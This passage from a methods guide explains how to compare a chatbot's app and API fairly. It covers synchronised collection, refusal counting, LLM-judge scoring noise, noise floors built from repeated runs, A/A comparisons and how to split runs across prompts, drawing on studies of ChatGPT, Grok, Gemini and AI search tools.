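or about 1 percentage point. The largest gap, 3.2 points, is more than three times that. Perhaps OpenAI treated the second account differently, or perhaps its three runs had some other condition in common. In either case, an evaluator who had used only that account would have underestimated the app's accuracy. She should rotate accounts and record which one produced each run, because any difference between accounts will otherwise look like ordinary run-to-run variation in the app.

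### Submitting on both channels at once

Collecting responses through the app is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 prompts per three-hour window. At that rate, one pass through their 1,458 prompts takes about 29 hours. A script can run the same prompts much faster through the API, so an evaluator who finishes one channel before starting the other may be comparing runs from different weeks.

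For each prompt, their software used a barrier that held back every session, including the API requests, until all of them had selected the right model, opened a fresh chat or request and prepared the text. It then released them together, so the prompt reached all the systems under test within seconds. Someone collecting runs by hand can approximate this by alternating between the channels, choosing at random which goes first for each prompt, and shuffling the order of the prompts. A change halfway through the study then affects both channels.

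The barrier protects comparisons between channels, but not every comparison between models. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Claude Haiku's runs date from 24 May and Claude Sonnet's from 11 to 18 March, so a difference between the two models could partly reflect the gap of about ten weeks between their runs.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the hour of the day or the day of the week helped predict a correct answer. Neither explained more than about 0.1% of the variation. The check would detect a regular daily or weekly pattern, such as worse answers at busy times, but it was not designed to find an update on a particular date.

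### A rating that changed in the app but not the API

Scarso and colleagues' study illustrates how much the date can matter. Their target statement moves from accepted ideas about evolution to the unsupported claim that migration erodes a population's genetic interests. They told each model to rate the statement's scientific reliability and to output only a whole number from 0 to 100. Two control statements received the expected ratings from every model on both channels: 95 to 100 for a textbook account of natural selection, and 0 to 5 for a discredited theory of inheritance.

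They tested the APIs by script, with 20 to 30 runs per condition, and the free web versions by hand. For the web versions they used two accounts per model, cleared the browser's cache between sessions and opened a new chat for each run. They collected data in four periods of two to eight days, with these results for the default versions of Grok:

| Period | Model label | Mean rating, API | Mean rating, web |
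|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October to 3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 24.8 | 33.2 (range 10 to 92) |
| 8 to 11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 24.8 | 71.0 |
| 23 to 24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| 14 to 15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 (13 of 15 runs gave 0) |

The channels differed by about 3 points in late November and by almost 70 in February. The API rating hardly moved between the two dates, so an evaluator who combined web runs from November with API runs from February would have found a gap of about 3 points and wrongly concluded that the channels still agreed. Repeating only the API test would not have revealed the change.

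The February average of 5.5 also hides how the ratings were split. Thirteen web runs returned 0, and the other two returned 40 and 42. When ratings form two separate peaks like this, the evaluator should report how often each rating occurred. One of the runs contained two answers, a 40 followed by a 0. Its score depends on whether the scoring rule takes the first number or the last, so she needs to fix the rule before she sees the data.

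A new instruction or filter for claims of this kind would explain the zeros at least as well as the breakdown that Scarso and colleagues infer. They infer a breakdown because the zeros came without any reasoning, while Grok's reasoning versions gave moderate ratings with explanations. This is not convincing, because the prompt forbade explanations and 0 is a defensible rating for the claim. The web version also rated the control statements correctly.

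The cause of the jump in early November is also uncertain. Scarso and colleagues attribute it to a "silent patch", noting that Elon Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts on 7 November. They say the behaviour changed overnight, but five days passed between their two collection periods. The new web rating of 71.0 is close to the 70.0 that a different model, Grok 4 Fast, received through the API two weeks later. So xAI may have changed the system prompts, or started serving a Fast model on the website under the old label.

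Collecting from both channels at the same time ensures that a difference between them is not just the result of testing on different dates. It does not show that both channels use the same version of the model. If a provider updates the app on Monday and the API on Thursday, a test on Wednesday will find a real difference that is gone by Friday. It also does not rule out hidden experiments on some users or separate servers for the two channels. The evaluator cannot tell from one session how long a difference lasts, so the whole comparison has to be repeated on other days. The two-month reversal in Kirgis and colleagues' API results also supports this precaution.

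### Capturing answers, failures and refusals

Getting text into and out of an app can be difficult. Wang and colleagues found that one app converted pasted prompts of several paragraphs into file attachments. The model would then have received a document on one channel and a message on the other, so they had the software enter the text directly in the chat box. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial chatbots, describes similar problems. Replika's input box accepted only text typed character by character, and Gemini displayed its answers gradually, so a script that read the page too early would have saved an incomplete answer. The audit's software reread the page until two successive readings matched. It also checked that each prompt had appeared in the chat before recording the exchange.

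When no complete answer arrives, the evaluator has to decide whether to try again. Wang and colleagues' software refreshed the page if nothing appeared within 90 seconds, and resubmitted the prompt in a new chat if the answer was still incomplete after 600 seconds. It did not retry refusals. This rule is sensible, but a safety filter that stops an answer halfway can look like a technical fault. If the software then retries until it gets a complete answer, it removes the difference the evaluator is looking for. The evaluator should therefore record every first attempt, including failed ones.

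Refusals need a separate count because the two channels may moderate content differently. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) submitted sensitive statements through both channels and found systematic differences in moderation. According to Klem and Peters' summary, the web versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 were stricter than their APIs.

An average rating can hide such a difference. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate Scarso and colleagues' target statement in all 15 web runs but rated it 25 in every API run. A table of mean ratings has no web figure for this model, so it would omit one of the clearest channel differences in the study. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs, and its reported mean covers only the other 14.

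Wang and colleagues recorded refusals but left them out of the accuracy calculation. This exclusion hardly matters for most benchmarks, because they could score 99.9% of all answers. It may matter more for AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist knowledge, where they also left out questions that the model did not attempt. Suppose the API answers 200 questions and gets 100 right, for a score of 50%. The app gets the same 100 right but does not attempt 40 of the others. Its score is then 100 out of 160, or 62.5%, although it got no more questions right. Their table of scorable answers shows 100% for this benchmark, so it apparently does not count the questions left out, and readers cannot tell how many there were on each channel.

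### Blind scoring with one pipeline

App answers often carry traces of the interface, such as citation buttons, model names or, for Claude, the words "Claude responded:". These can confuse scoring software and reveal the channel to a human grader. Wang and colleagues saved each complete web page, then extracted the answer and reduced it to plain text. They used the same scoring software for both channels, mostly a combination of pattern matching and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to identify the chosen answer.

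One of them checked 1,280 answers by hand and disagreed with the software on 17. Apart from a random sample on AA-Omniscience, she checked only answers that the software had marked as wrong or unreadable, so this low error rate is weak evidence of how rarely the software accepted wrong answers as right.

Ratings of tone or quality are harder to automate. Klem and Peters used GPT-4o to decide whether an answer was sycophantic, and had two people score a sample of 100 answers without knowing the model or channel. The two raters agreed with each other on 74% to 83% of the answers, depending on the type of sycophancy, while GPT-4o agreed with either of them on only 59% to 70%. GPT-4o flagged 53% of answers for one type, accepting the user's framing of the conflict, while the raters flagged 31% and 36%.

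### Separating scoring noise from variation in the answers

A language model used as a judge can give the same answer two different scores. This *scoring noise* adds to the differences between runs, and it can make a channel look less consistent than it is. Let $s_{ij}$ be the $j$th score that a judge gives to the $i$th answer to a prompt. Then

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score for the prompt, $a_i$ is the amount by which answer $i$ differs from it, and $e_{ij}$ is the error in that particular scoring. If the judge scores each answer once, the variance of the scores is $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2$, and the evaluator cannot tell the two parts apart. If it scores each saved answer several times, the differences between scores of the same answer can only come from the judge, and they give an estimate of $\sigma_e^2$. Suppose that single scores have a variance of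 4, and repeated scores of the same answer have a variance of 1.5. The answers themselves then account for the remaining 2.5.

The judge can account for a large share of the variance in scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers to 29 questions 50 times, and about 45% of the variance came from the judges changing their scores. By a related measure, the share was 42% for GPT-4o mini and 23% for the newer GPT-4.1 mini, so the choice of judge affects how much noise the scoring adds.

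Averaging over many answers reduces this noise but may not make it negligible. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored each of 200 answers per task ten times. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the full range across models, but about as large as the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, and a channel effect may well be no bigger than that gap.

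Re-scoring cannot reveal an error that the judge makes every time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that such errors merge with the real differences between answers in the term $a_i$ above. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this in essay marking, where judges gave consistent scores that were wrong in a direction specific to each judge. It concludes that in such cases "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

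If GPT-4o wrongly flags answers as sycophantic equally often on both channels, much of the error cancels out in the difference between them. But if the app's answers are warmer in tone and GPT-4o scores warmth as sycophancy, part of the apparent channel effect comes from the judge. Klem and Peters report the agreement between people and the judge for both channels combined, which doesn't rule this out. Having people score a blind sample from each channel, and reporting the judge's error rate for each, would address this. The evaluator should also submit the answers from both channels to the judge in one shuffled batch. The judge is usually a hosted model too, and an update between two batches would look like a difference between the channels.

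### Limits on browser automation

Wang and colleagues warn that providers' terms of service may prohibit automated use of the app, even for research. They published their software with guidance on limiting the rate of requests and complying with the terms and the law, but this does not give anyone else permission to use it, so an evaluator has to check each app's terms before she begins. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), on auditing chatbots during elections, notes that special API access for researchers is rare, so auditors have to build their own collection software.

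Apps try to detect and block automated visitors, and Klem and Peters note that a change to the page layout can interrupt collection. In both Wang and colleagues' study and the *FORGETMENOT* audit, a person logged in by hand before the software took over. A provider may also handle sessions it suspects of automation differently without blocking them. Entering a small set of prompts by hand at the same time would help check for this.

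Where automation is not allowed, *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes two options, questioning the real chatbot by hand or building a copy and questioning it by script. The copy is faster and probably cheaper, but it cannot be used to compare the channels because it runs on the API. The evaluator therefore has to collect the app runs by hand, which makes the samples much smaller. Scarso and colleagues' 15 web runs per model were enough to expose a gap of 70 points, but detecting an effect of a few points would take far more runs than most people could enter by hand.

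## Building the noise floor

Once the evaluator has collected and scored her runs, she can measure how much each channel differs from itself and how much the two differ from each other. This takes at least two runs of every prompt on each channel. It also takes a measure of the difference between two outcomes, usually on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The calculation has four steps:

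1. For each prompt, compute the difference between every pair of API runs and average the results. Do the same for the app runs.
2. Average these two figures. This is the noise floor for the prompt.
3. Compute the difference between every API run and every app run of the prompt, average the results and subtract the noise floor. This is the prompt's *excess difference*.
4. Average the excess difference over all prompts.

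With $D_i$ for the average difference between two runs of prompt $i$, the excess difference is

$$E_i = D_i(\text{API, app}) - \frac{D_i(\text{API, API}) + D_i(\text{app, app})}{2}$$

An excess near zero means switching channels changes the answer about as much as asking again on the same channel. Averaging within each prompt first gives every prompt the same weight, even if failed runs leave some with fewer pairs. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) uses the same formula to compare ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity with one another, and calls the excess the "engine penalty". Its data cover 200 prompts, each sent to each product's website 50 times for each of two countries.

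### An example with cited sources

Suppose she asks both channels three times whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets, and records the websites that each answer cites. Each letter stands for a website:

| Run | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, E, F |
| 2 | A, B, D | A, E, F |
| 3 | A, C, D | A, B, E |

The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of items they share, divided by the number of different items in the two sets together. API runs 1 and 2 share two websites (A and B) out of four (A, B, C and D), so their overlap is 0.5. The other two pairs of API runs also have an overlap of 0.5. In the app, runs 1 and 2 cite the same websites, for an overlap of 1, and each has an overlap of 0.5 with run 3. The average for the app is 0.667. There are nine pairs across the channels:

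| | App 1 | App 2 | App 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| API 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| API 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| API 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The overlaps across the channels average 0.267. The difference is 1 minus the overlap, which gives 0.5 within the API, 0.333 within the app and 0.733 across the channels. The noise floor is the average of 0.5 and 0.333, or 0.417, and the excess difference is 0.733 − 0.417, or about 0.32. So she would have found a difference more than half as large, on average, by asking the same channel twice.

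She must not pair a run with itself. Averaging a full table of differences would do this, because the diagonal compares each run with itself and contains only zeros. With three runs, the diagonal is a third of the table, and including it would lower the API's figure from 0.5 to 0.33. If both channels refused a prompt in 30% of runs, this mistake alone would produce an excess of 14 percentage points.

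The excess for a single prompt can also be negative. If each channel refuses in one of its three runs, two-thirds of the same-channel pairs disagree but only four of the nine cross-channel pairs do, for an excess of −0.22. This happens by chance because there are so few runs. She should keep negative values in the average, because setting them to zero would leave only the positive chance errors and bias the average upward.

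### Why agreement can miss a ten-point gap

For a yes-or-no outcome such as a refusal, the difference between two runs is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. Let $p$ be the app's refusal rate for a prompt and $q$ the API's. Two app runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two API runs with probability $2q(1-q)$, so the noise floor is $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$. One run from each channel disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Subtracting the floor gives

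$$\begin{aligned} E &= (p + q - 2pq) - (p - p^2 + q - q^2) \\ &= p^2 - 2pq + q^2 = (p-q)^2 \end{aligned}$$

The excess disagreement over the floor is therefore the square of the gap between the two refusal rates. If the app refuses the filing-cabinet question in 90% of runs and the API in 80%, the channels disagree 26% of the time. The floor is 25%, the average of the disagreement rates between runs on the same channel, which are 18% for the app and 32% for the API. An evaluator who reported 74% agreement across channels and 75% within them might conclude that the channels are interchangeable, although the API gives out the instructions twice as often.

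For yes-or-no outcomes, she should therefore compare the rates directly. However, comparing average rates can also miss differences, because those in opposite directions cancel out. If the app refuses 30 points more often on half of the prompts and 30 points less often on the other half, the average gap is zero, but the excess disagreement is 0.3², or 9%.

The excess also separates the two cases that look the same in single runs. It is zero if chance alone produces the 42% disagreement, and 42% if each channel always repeats its own answer to a given prompt.

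For outcomes with more than two values, such as refusal, partial answer and full compliance, the excess is half the sum of the squared gaps, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the rates of outcome $k$ on the two channels. Squaring makes small gaps look negligible here also.

### A separate floor for each channel

The app may vary more than the API. In the study by Wang and colleagues, test-retest agreement averaged 96.9% for the API and 94.8% for the app. The app was less repeatable for all seven systems, though only by 0.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6. The largest gap on a single benchmark was 18.4 points, for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

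Using only one channel's noise floor can give very wrong results. Suppose the API always answers a question correctly and the app does so in 90% of runs. Two API runs never disagree, two app runs disagree 18% of the time, and an API run and an app run disagree 10% of the time. The excess disagreement between channels is then 10 points if we subtract the API's floor and −8 points if we subtract the app's. Only subtracting the average of the two floors, 9%, gives the correct excess of 1 point, which is the square of the difference in accuracy (0.1²).

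Wang and colleagues present the app's lower repeatability as a finding in addition to its lower accuracy, but the two are closely linked when answers are scored as right or wrong. In the example above, a 10-point loss in accuracy brings an 18-point loss in repeatability. They also note that some of the largest gaps in repeatability and accuracy occurred on the same benchmarks, as this link would lead one to expect.

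In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) used a single noise floor to check their method of data collection. They collected Google results automatically through SerpAPI, a commercial search retriever, and wanted to know whether people using a browser would see the same sources. For 100 queries, they compared ranked lists of sources by rank-biased overlap, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results.

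| | Two automated collections | Two manual collections | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary search results | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Grossman and colleagues conclude that automated collection represents real use, because automated and manual lists are about as similar as two automated lists. But manual lists resembled each other more closely than they resembled automated lists. The difference between the methods exceeds the average of the automated and manual noise floors by 0.03 for AI Overviews and 0.06 for ordinary results. These gaps are small and may be due to chance or to the automated searches coming from two cities, but the figures still do not show that the two methods are equivalent.

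### Choosing a measure of difference

For ratings, the absolute difference between two scores is usually the best choice. Counting matches would treat ratings of 74 and 75 as no more alike than 0 and 75. Squaring the differences makes the excess depend only on the two channels' average ratings, so it can miss other differences between them. Suppose the app always rates a claim 50, while the API rates it 0 half the time and 100 the other half. The excess is zero with squared differences because both averages are 50. With absolute differences, the cross-channel difference is 50 and the floor is 25 (the average of 0 for the app and 50 for the API), so the excess is 25.

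Jaccard overlap suits sets, such as cited sources or recommended products. The evaluator has to decide what counts as the same item. Two answers that cite different pages of the same website overlap by domain but not by page. If order matters, she can use rank-biased overlap instead. She also needs a rule for empty sets. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues score two empty lists as identical, and an empty list against a non-empty one as completely different. Excluding empty sets could hide a channel effect if, for example, the app often cites nothing and the API always cites something.

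Jaccard overlap also falls when one channel lists more items than the other. If the API cites four websites and the app cites the same four plus four others, the overlap is 0.5. Reporting the average number of items per channel shows whether this could explain the excess.

The noise floor is hardest to build for free text. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' data, at most 0.062% of pairs of runs from the same engine had identical text, so exact matching is useless for long answers.

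A less strict measure compares the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The evaluator needs to know what range of similarity scores to expect. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers, an AI search tool, the same 10,000 questions three times. For questions from larger Reddit communities, repeated answers had a median similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.33 for answers to different questions from the same community. On this scale, an excess of 0.05 over the noise floor would be nearly a tenth of the gap between the two medians.

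Evaluators can often learn more by extracting the features that matter from the text, such as the treatments it mentions or whether it includes advice to see a doctor, and comparing these as sets or yes-or-no outcomes.

### Which variation belongs in the floor

Two runs from the same channel should differ in every way that two runs from different channels do, except the channel. Otherwise, subtracting the noise floor from the cross-channel difference leaves some of the noise in the excess.

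Suppose the channel has no effect on a prompt's refusal rate, but the rate changes with the provider's servers and is 10% on half of all days and 50% on the other half. The evaluator submits all her API runs on one day and all her app runs on another. On average, two runs from the same day disagree 34% of the time, and two runs from different days disagree 42% of the time. She therefore finds 8 percentage points more disagreement between channels than within them, entirely because of the dates. A noise floor built from back-to-back runs on one account has the same weakness if she compares channels across accounts and days.

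She can avoid this by submitting several runs on both channels each day, comparing only runs from the same day and then averaging over the days. If she submits just one run per channel on each of three days, two runs from the same channel always come from different days, but three of the nine cross-channel pairs share a day. She should leave those three pairs out, because if the refusal rate in the example changed on both channels at once, including them would make the excess nearly 3 points too low.

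If the cross-channel pairs involve several app accounts or types of device, so should the pairs used for the app's floor. Grossman and colleagues found that two simultaneous AI Overviews for the same query had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.66 when the device and location were the same, 0.64 when the location differed and 0.55 when the device differed. A floor measured on one type of device would therefore be too low for a comparison that mixes phones and desktops.

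A few minutes between runs may not matter. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues usually collected all 50 runs of a prompt within about ten minutes, and answers submitted further apart were no less similar. They make no claim about longer periods. Goyal and colleagues repeated their questions only about five hours apart so that new Reddit posts would have little effect on the results. This suits measuring the tool's own randomness, but it could give too low a floor for channels tested weeks apart.

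### A/A comparisons

In an *A/A comparison*, the evaluator takes two batches of runs from the same channel, labels one "API" and the other "app", and puts them through the whole analysis. The true channel effect is zero, so any difference she finds comes from chance or from a fault in her procedure.

The way the evaluator forms the batches determines what the comparison can detect. Splitting the runs at random mainly tests the calculation, and would expose a mistake such as pairing runs with themselves. Splitting them by account, day or research assistant shows whether that factor affects the results. The 3-point gap that Wang and colleagues found between ChatGPT accounts on a test of social bias was in effect a failed A/A comparison. A successful one does not show that she has matched the channels properly, because each channel could pass its own even if the app searched the web in every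 run and the API never did.

In 2013, Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues used the same idea in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* to test how much Google's results depended on who was searching. For each characteristic, they created one account per value and a duplicate of one of them. To test gender, for example, they used a male account, an account marked "other" and two identical female accounts. All of them submitted the same 120 queries at the same time, every day for a week. The results for different genders differed no more than those of the two female accounts, so the researchers found no sign that gender mattered. Location did matter, as accounts in different states typically differed by about one result in ten.

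Hannak and colleagues recruited 200 people with active Google accounts. Whenever one of them searched, software submitted the same query from two new accounts. The researchers called the difference between the two new accounts' results "the noise floor". On average, a result was 11.7 percentage points more likely to differ between a person and a new account than between the two new accounts.

This noise floor covers only one side of the comparison, because the participants ran each query once. If Google's results varied more from search to search for established accounts, part of the 11.7 points was noise. But the participants' searches used an unencrypted connection, for which Google switched off some personalisation, so Hannak and colleagues considered the figure a lower bound.

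One of their tests also found an unexpected difference between machines that should have been interchangeable. Of 22 machines rented in the same Virginia data centre, nine received results aimed at users in the United Kingdom. The researchers suspected an error in a database that matches internet addresses to places, and stopped using those nine. An evaluator who had tested one channel from one of these machines and the second channel from any of the remaining 13 would have found a large difference that the channels did not cause.

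*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), a longer version of the paper, kept the duplicate account. Both versions used the ordinary search page because search APIs sometimes returned different results.

In 2015, Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues extended the method in *Location, Location, Location* by submitting every query twice from every location. They found much more noise than the 2013 study had, and searches for local places such as "school" were far noisier than searches for politicians. After they subtracted the noise, 18% to 34% of the results for local searches still varied with location, while the differences for politicians and controversial topics were close to the noise floor. A single floor for all queries would have been too low for local searches and too high for the rest.

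In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' study, differences between individual prompts accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how repeatable AI answers were, while topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5%. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the noise floor on her own prompts.

### Fifty health questions

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, used this method to compare ChatGPT directly with the API. They took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical consultation website and submitted each one three times per channel to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, for 600 answers in total. In the app, they used temporary chats. In the API, they left the system prompt empty and chose settings to match the app as closely as they could. Web search was on for GPT-5.4 and off for GPT-5.3 in the API.

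For each question, they computed the Jaccard overlap for the three pairs of runs within each channel and the nine pairs across channels. They compared the sources GPT-5.4 cited and two kinds of medical content: the level of care an answer named, such as self-care or an emergency department, and the clinical concepts it added to those in the question, such as tests and diagnoses. GPT-5.4 also extracted the medical content, using the same list of concepts for all answers to a question.

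| Outcome | Overlap within channels | Overlap across channels | Excess difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, GPT-5.4 | 0.175 | 0.109 | 0.066 |
| Domains, GPT-5.4 | 0.389 | 0.298 | 0.091 |
| Clinical concepts, GPT-5.3 | 0.653 | 0.615 | 0.038 |
| Clinical concepts, GPT-5.4 | 0.619 | 0.586 | 0.033 |
| Levels of care, GPT-5.3 | 0.696 | 0.664 | 0.032 |
| Levels of care, GPT-5.4 | 0.740 | 0.714 | 0.026 |

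Two answers from the same channel shared only 17% to 18% of their cited web pages, while an API answer and an app answer shared 10.9%. With four or five pages per answer, that is roughly 1.3 shared pages within a channel and 0.9 across channels. The channel effect on sources is clear (p < 0.001 for both pages and domains), but it is much smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Without the noise floor, the 10.9% would make the channel effect look much larger than it is.

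The excess is larger for domains than for pages, but the drop as a proportion of the within-channel overlap is smaller, at 23% for domains and 38% for pages. When floors are this different, ranking outcomes by their excess can therefore mislead an evaluator about which outcome the channel affects more.

The API and the app had almost the same floor for cited pages (0.173 and 0.177) and for domains (0.391 and 0.386), so it is unlikely that one channel's runs were done close together and the other's were spread out. Pu and colleagues collected the runs over three weeks in April 2026 but do not report the order. If they ran each channel's repeats together and the two channels on different days, changes in the search results could account for some of the excess.

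The medical content differed less. For clinical concepts, the excess was small but statistically significant for both models (p = 0.012 and 0.013, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The excess for levels of care was nearly as large but not significant, because it varied more between questions. Part of the difference in clinical concepts may reflect how many concepts the answers mentioned. With GPT-5.3, the app added an average of 6.7 concepts and the API 5.9, while with GPT-5.4 the API added more.

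In August, Pu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health, a health-focused part of the app, with GPT-5.3. It activated for only 42 of the 50 questions, because the other eight concerned someone else's health. The clinical concepts in its answers overlapped with those from the ordinary app by 0.645, against a floor of 0.654. The two sets were about four months apart, so neither time nor the health features made much difference to this outcome. That makes it less likely that a gap of a few days between the channels caused the April result for GPT-5.3.

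The largest differences were in form and tone, and several changed direction between the two models:

| Average per answer, or share of answers | GPT-5.3 API | GPT-5.3 app | GPT-5.4 API | GPT-5.4 app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 268 | 377 | 425 | 451 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Contains an emoji | 0.7% | 36.7% | 0% | 0% |
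| Asks the user for more information | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.7% | 52.0% |

Pu and colleagues found that with GPT-5.3, the app's responses were easier to read than the API's, used more lists and asked for more information. With GPT-5.4, all three differences were reversed. The differences were significant for both models (p < 0.001). Kirgis and colleagues had also reported a reversal between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but theirs was within the noise.

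Pu and colleagues' results show that a finding for one setup does not carry over to another. They conclude that the difference between channels is not stable across model versions, but GPT-5.4 also used extended reasoning and web search, while GPT-5.3 used neither, so either of these could have caused the reversal. The result for length also depends on whether the preamble to GPT-5.4's app answers is counted. This short preamble described how the model would approach the question, and the API answers lacked it. Without the preamble, the app's answers averaged 380 words and were shorter than the API's.

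### How repeatable cited sources are

Other studies of AI search also find low repeatability. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) submitted 200 queries on each of three consumer topics (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) once a day for nine days. The table compares his results with those from other studies. The figures from Sielinski and Goyal and colleagues are medians, and the rest are averages.

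| Study | System | Items compared | Time between runs | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sielinski | Gemini | Domains | 1 to 8 days | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| Sielinski | SearchGPT (OpenAI) | Domains | 1 to 8 days | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Sielinski | Perplexity | Domains | 1 to 8 days | 0.50 |
| Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | Gemini | Domains | Usually minutes | 0.38 |
| Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | ChatGPT | Domains | Usually minutes | 0.54 |
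| Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | Perplexity | Domains | Usually minutes | 0.85 |
| Grossman and colleagues | Google AI Overviews | Pages | None | 0.66 |
| Goyal and colleagues | Reddit Answers, larger communities | Posts | About 5 hours or more | 0.60 |
| Goyal and colleagues | Reddit Answers, smaller communities | Posts | About 5 hours or more | 0.43 |

Gemini was the least repeatable and Perplexity the most in both studies that tested them, but the scores differed widely, with Perplexity at 0.50 in one study and 0.85 in the other. Sielinski collected Perplexity's citations from API responses in February 2026 and waited at least a day between runs. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used the public website in July, with different prompts and only minutes between runs. Any of these differences could have affected the scores, so an evaluator cannot use a noise floor from another study, even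 for a product of the same name.

The time between runs probably doesn't fully explain the changes in sources. Sielinski also submitted the running-gear queries every ten minutes for about four hours. The sources still changed between rounds, although the web can hardly have changed much in ten minutes, and the three systems ranked in the same order of stability as before.

An average overlap can also hide a split between very similar and very different pairs. In Goyal and colleagues' study, 41.8% of the pairs of repeated runs on questions from larger communities used exactly the same posts. The median overlap among the other pairs was only 0.26, so few pairs were close to the overall median of 0.60. In Sielinski's data, 6% to 9% of the pairs of SearchGPT answers had no domain in common, and 5% to 8% had identical sets. Finding no shared sources between one API answer and one app answer would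 therefore be weak evidence of a channel effect.

Whether repeatable sources lead to repeatable answers depends on the product. When Reddit Answers used the same posts twice for a question from the larger communities, it wrote nearly identical text 89.6% of the time, compared with one of 8,657 pairs when the posts differed. Almost all of the variation came from the search step. ChatGPT's answers varied even when the search query and cited domains were the same. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' study, such pairs of answers had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.82 in the items they listed, compared with 0.77 when only the query was the same. An evaluator who wants to know whether the channels give different advice therefore has to measure a noise floor for the advice as well as for the sources.

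## How many prompts and how many runs

An evaluator with 500 runs per channel could run 500 prompts once each, 100 prompts five times each, or something in between. The choice affects how precisely she can estimate the average gap between the channels and whether she can estimate a noise floor at all.

### The variance of the average gap

Let $d_i$ be the channel effect on prompt $i$, for example the app's long-run refusal rate minus the API's. Suppose her prompts are a random sample of the prompts she cares about, and that $d_i$ varies across such prompts with variance $\tau^2$. She observes only the difference between two averages of $K$ runs. If the runs are independent, each average adds an error with variance $v/K$, where $v$ is the run variance on that channel. The observed gap for a single prompt therefore has variance $\tau^2 + (v_{\text{app}} + v_{\text{API}})/K$, and averaging over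 $n$ prompts divides this by $n$:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average gap}) = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{v_{\text{app}} + v_{\text{API}}}{nK}$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, the run variance is half the rate at which two runs on the same channel disagree. The sum $v_{\text{app}} + v_{\text{API}}$ is therefore the noise floor, and the second term is that floor divided by the number of runs per channel.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived the same formula for two models that answer the same questions. The formula has no term for a prompt's overall refusal rate, because a prompt that both channels usually refuse adds about the same amount to both averages.

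The first term drops out if the evaluator's claim covers only the prompts she ran. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where only the fixed set matters. The claim that "the app refuses more medical questions than the API" covers medical questions in general, so it needs both terms.

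Leaving out the first term can make a result look more certain than it is. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed a leaderboard for AI agents whose published error bars covered only reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those error bars separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the error bars also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, they separated none.

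### Dividing 500 runs

The table shows the standard error of the average gap, in percentage points, for 500 runs per channel. It assumes a run variance of 0.15 on each channel, which means two runs on the same channel disagree 30% of the time. The two middle columns use different assumed standard deviations ($\tau$) for the channel effect across prompts.

| Prompts × runs | $\tau$ = 0.15 | $\tau$ = 0.30 | These prompts only |
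|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 250 × 2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 100 × 5 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 50 × 10 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

With $\tau$ = 0.15, running 250 prompts twice instead of 500 prompts once increases the standard error by only 3%. If the channel effect varies more, with $\tau$ = 0.30, the increase is 11%. The second run gives the evaluator 250 pairs of runs per channel from which to calculate a noise floor, so two runs on many prompts is a good default.

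*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to prompt wording, used only one run for each item and wording, so it treats its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound that may include run-to-run noise.

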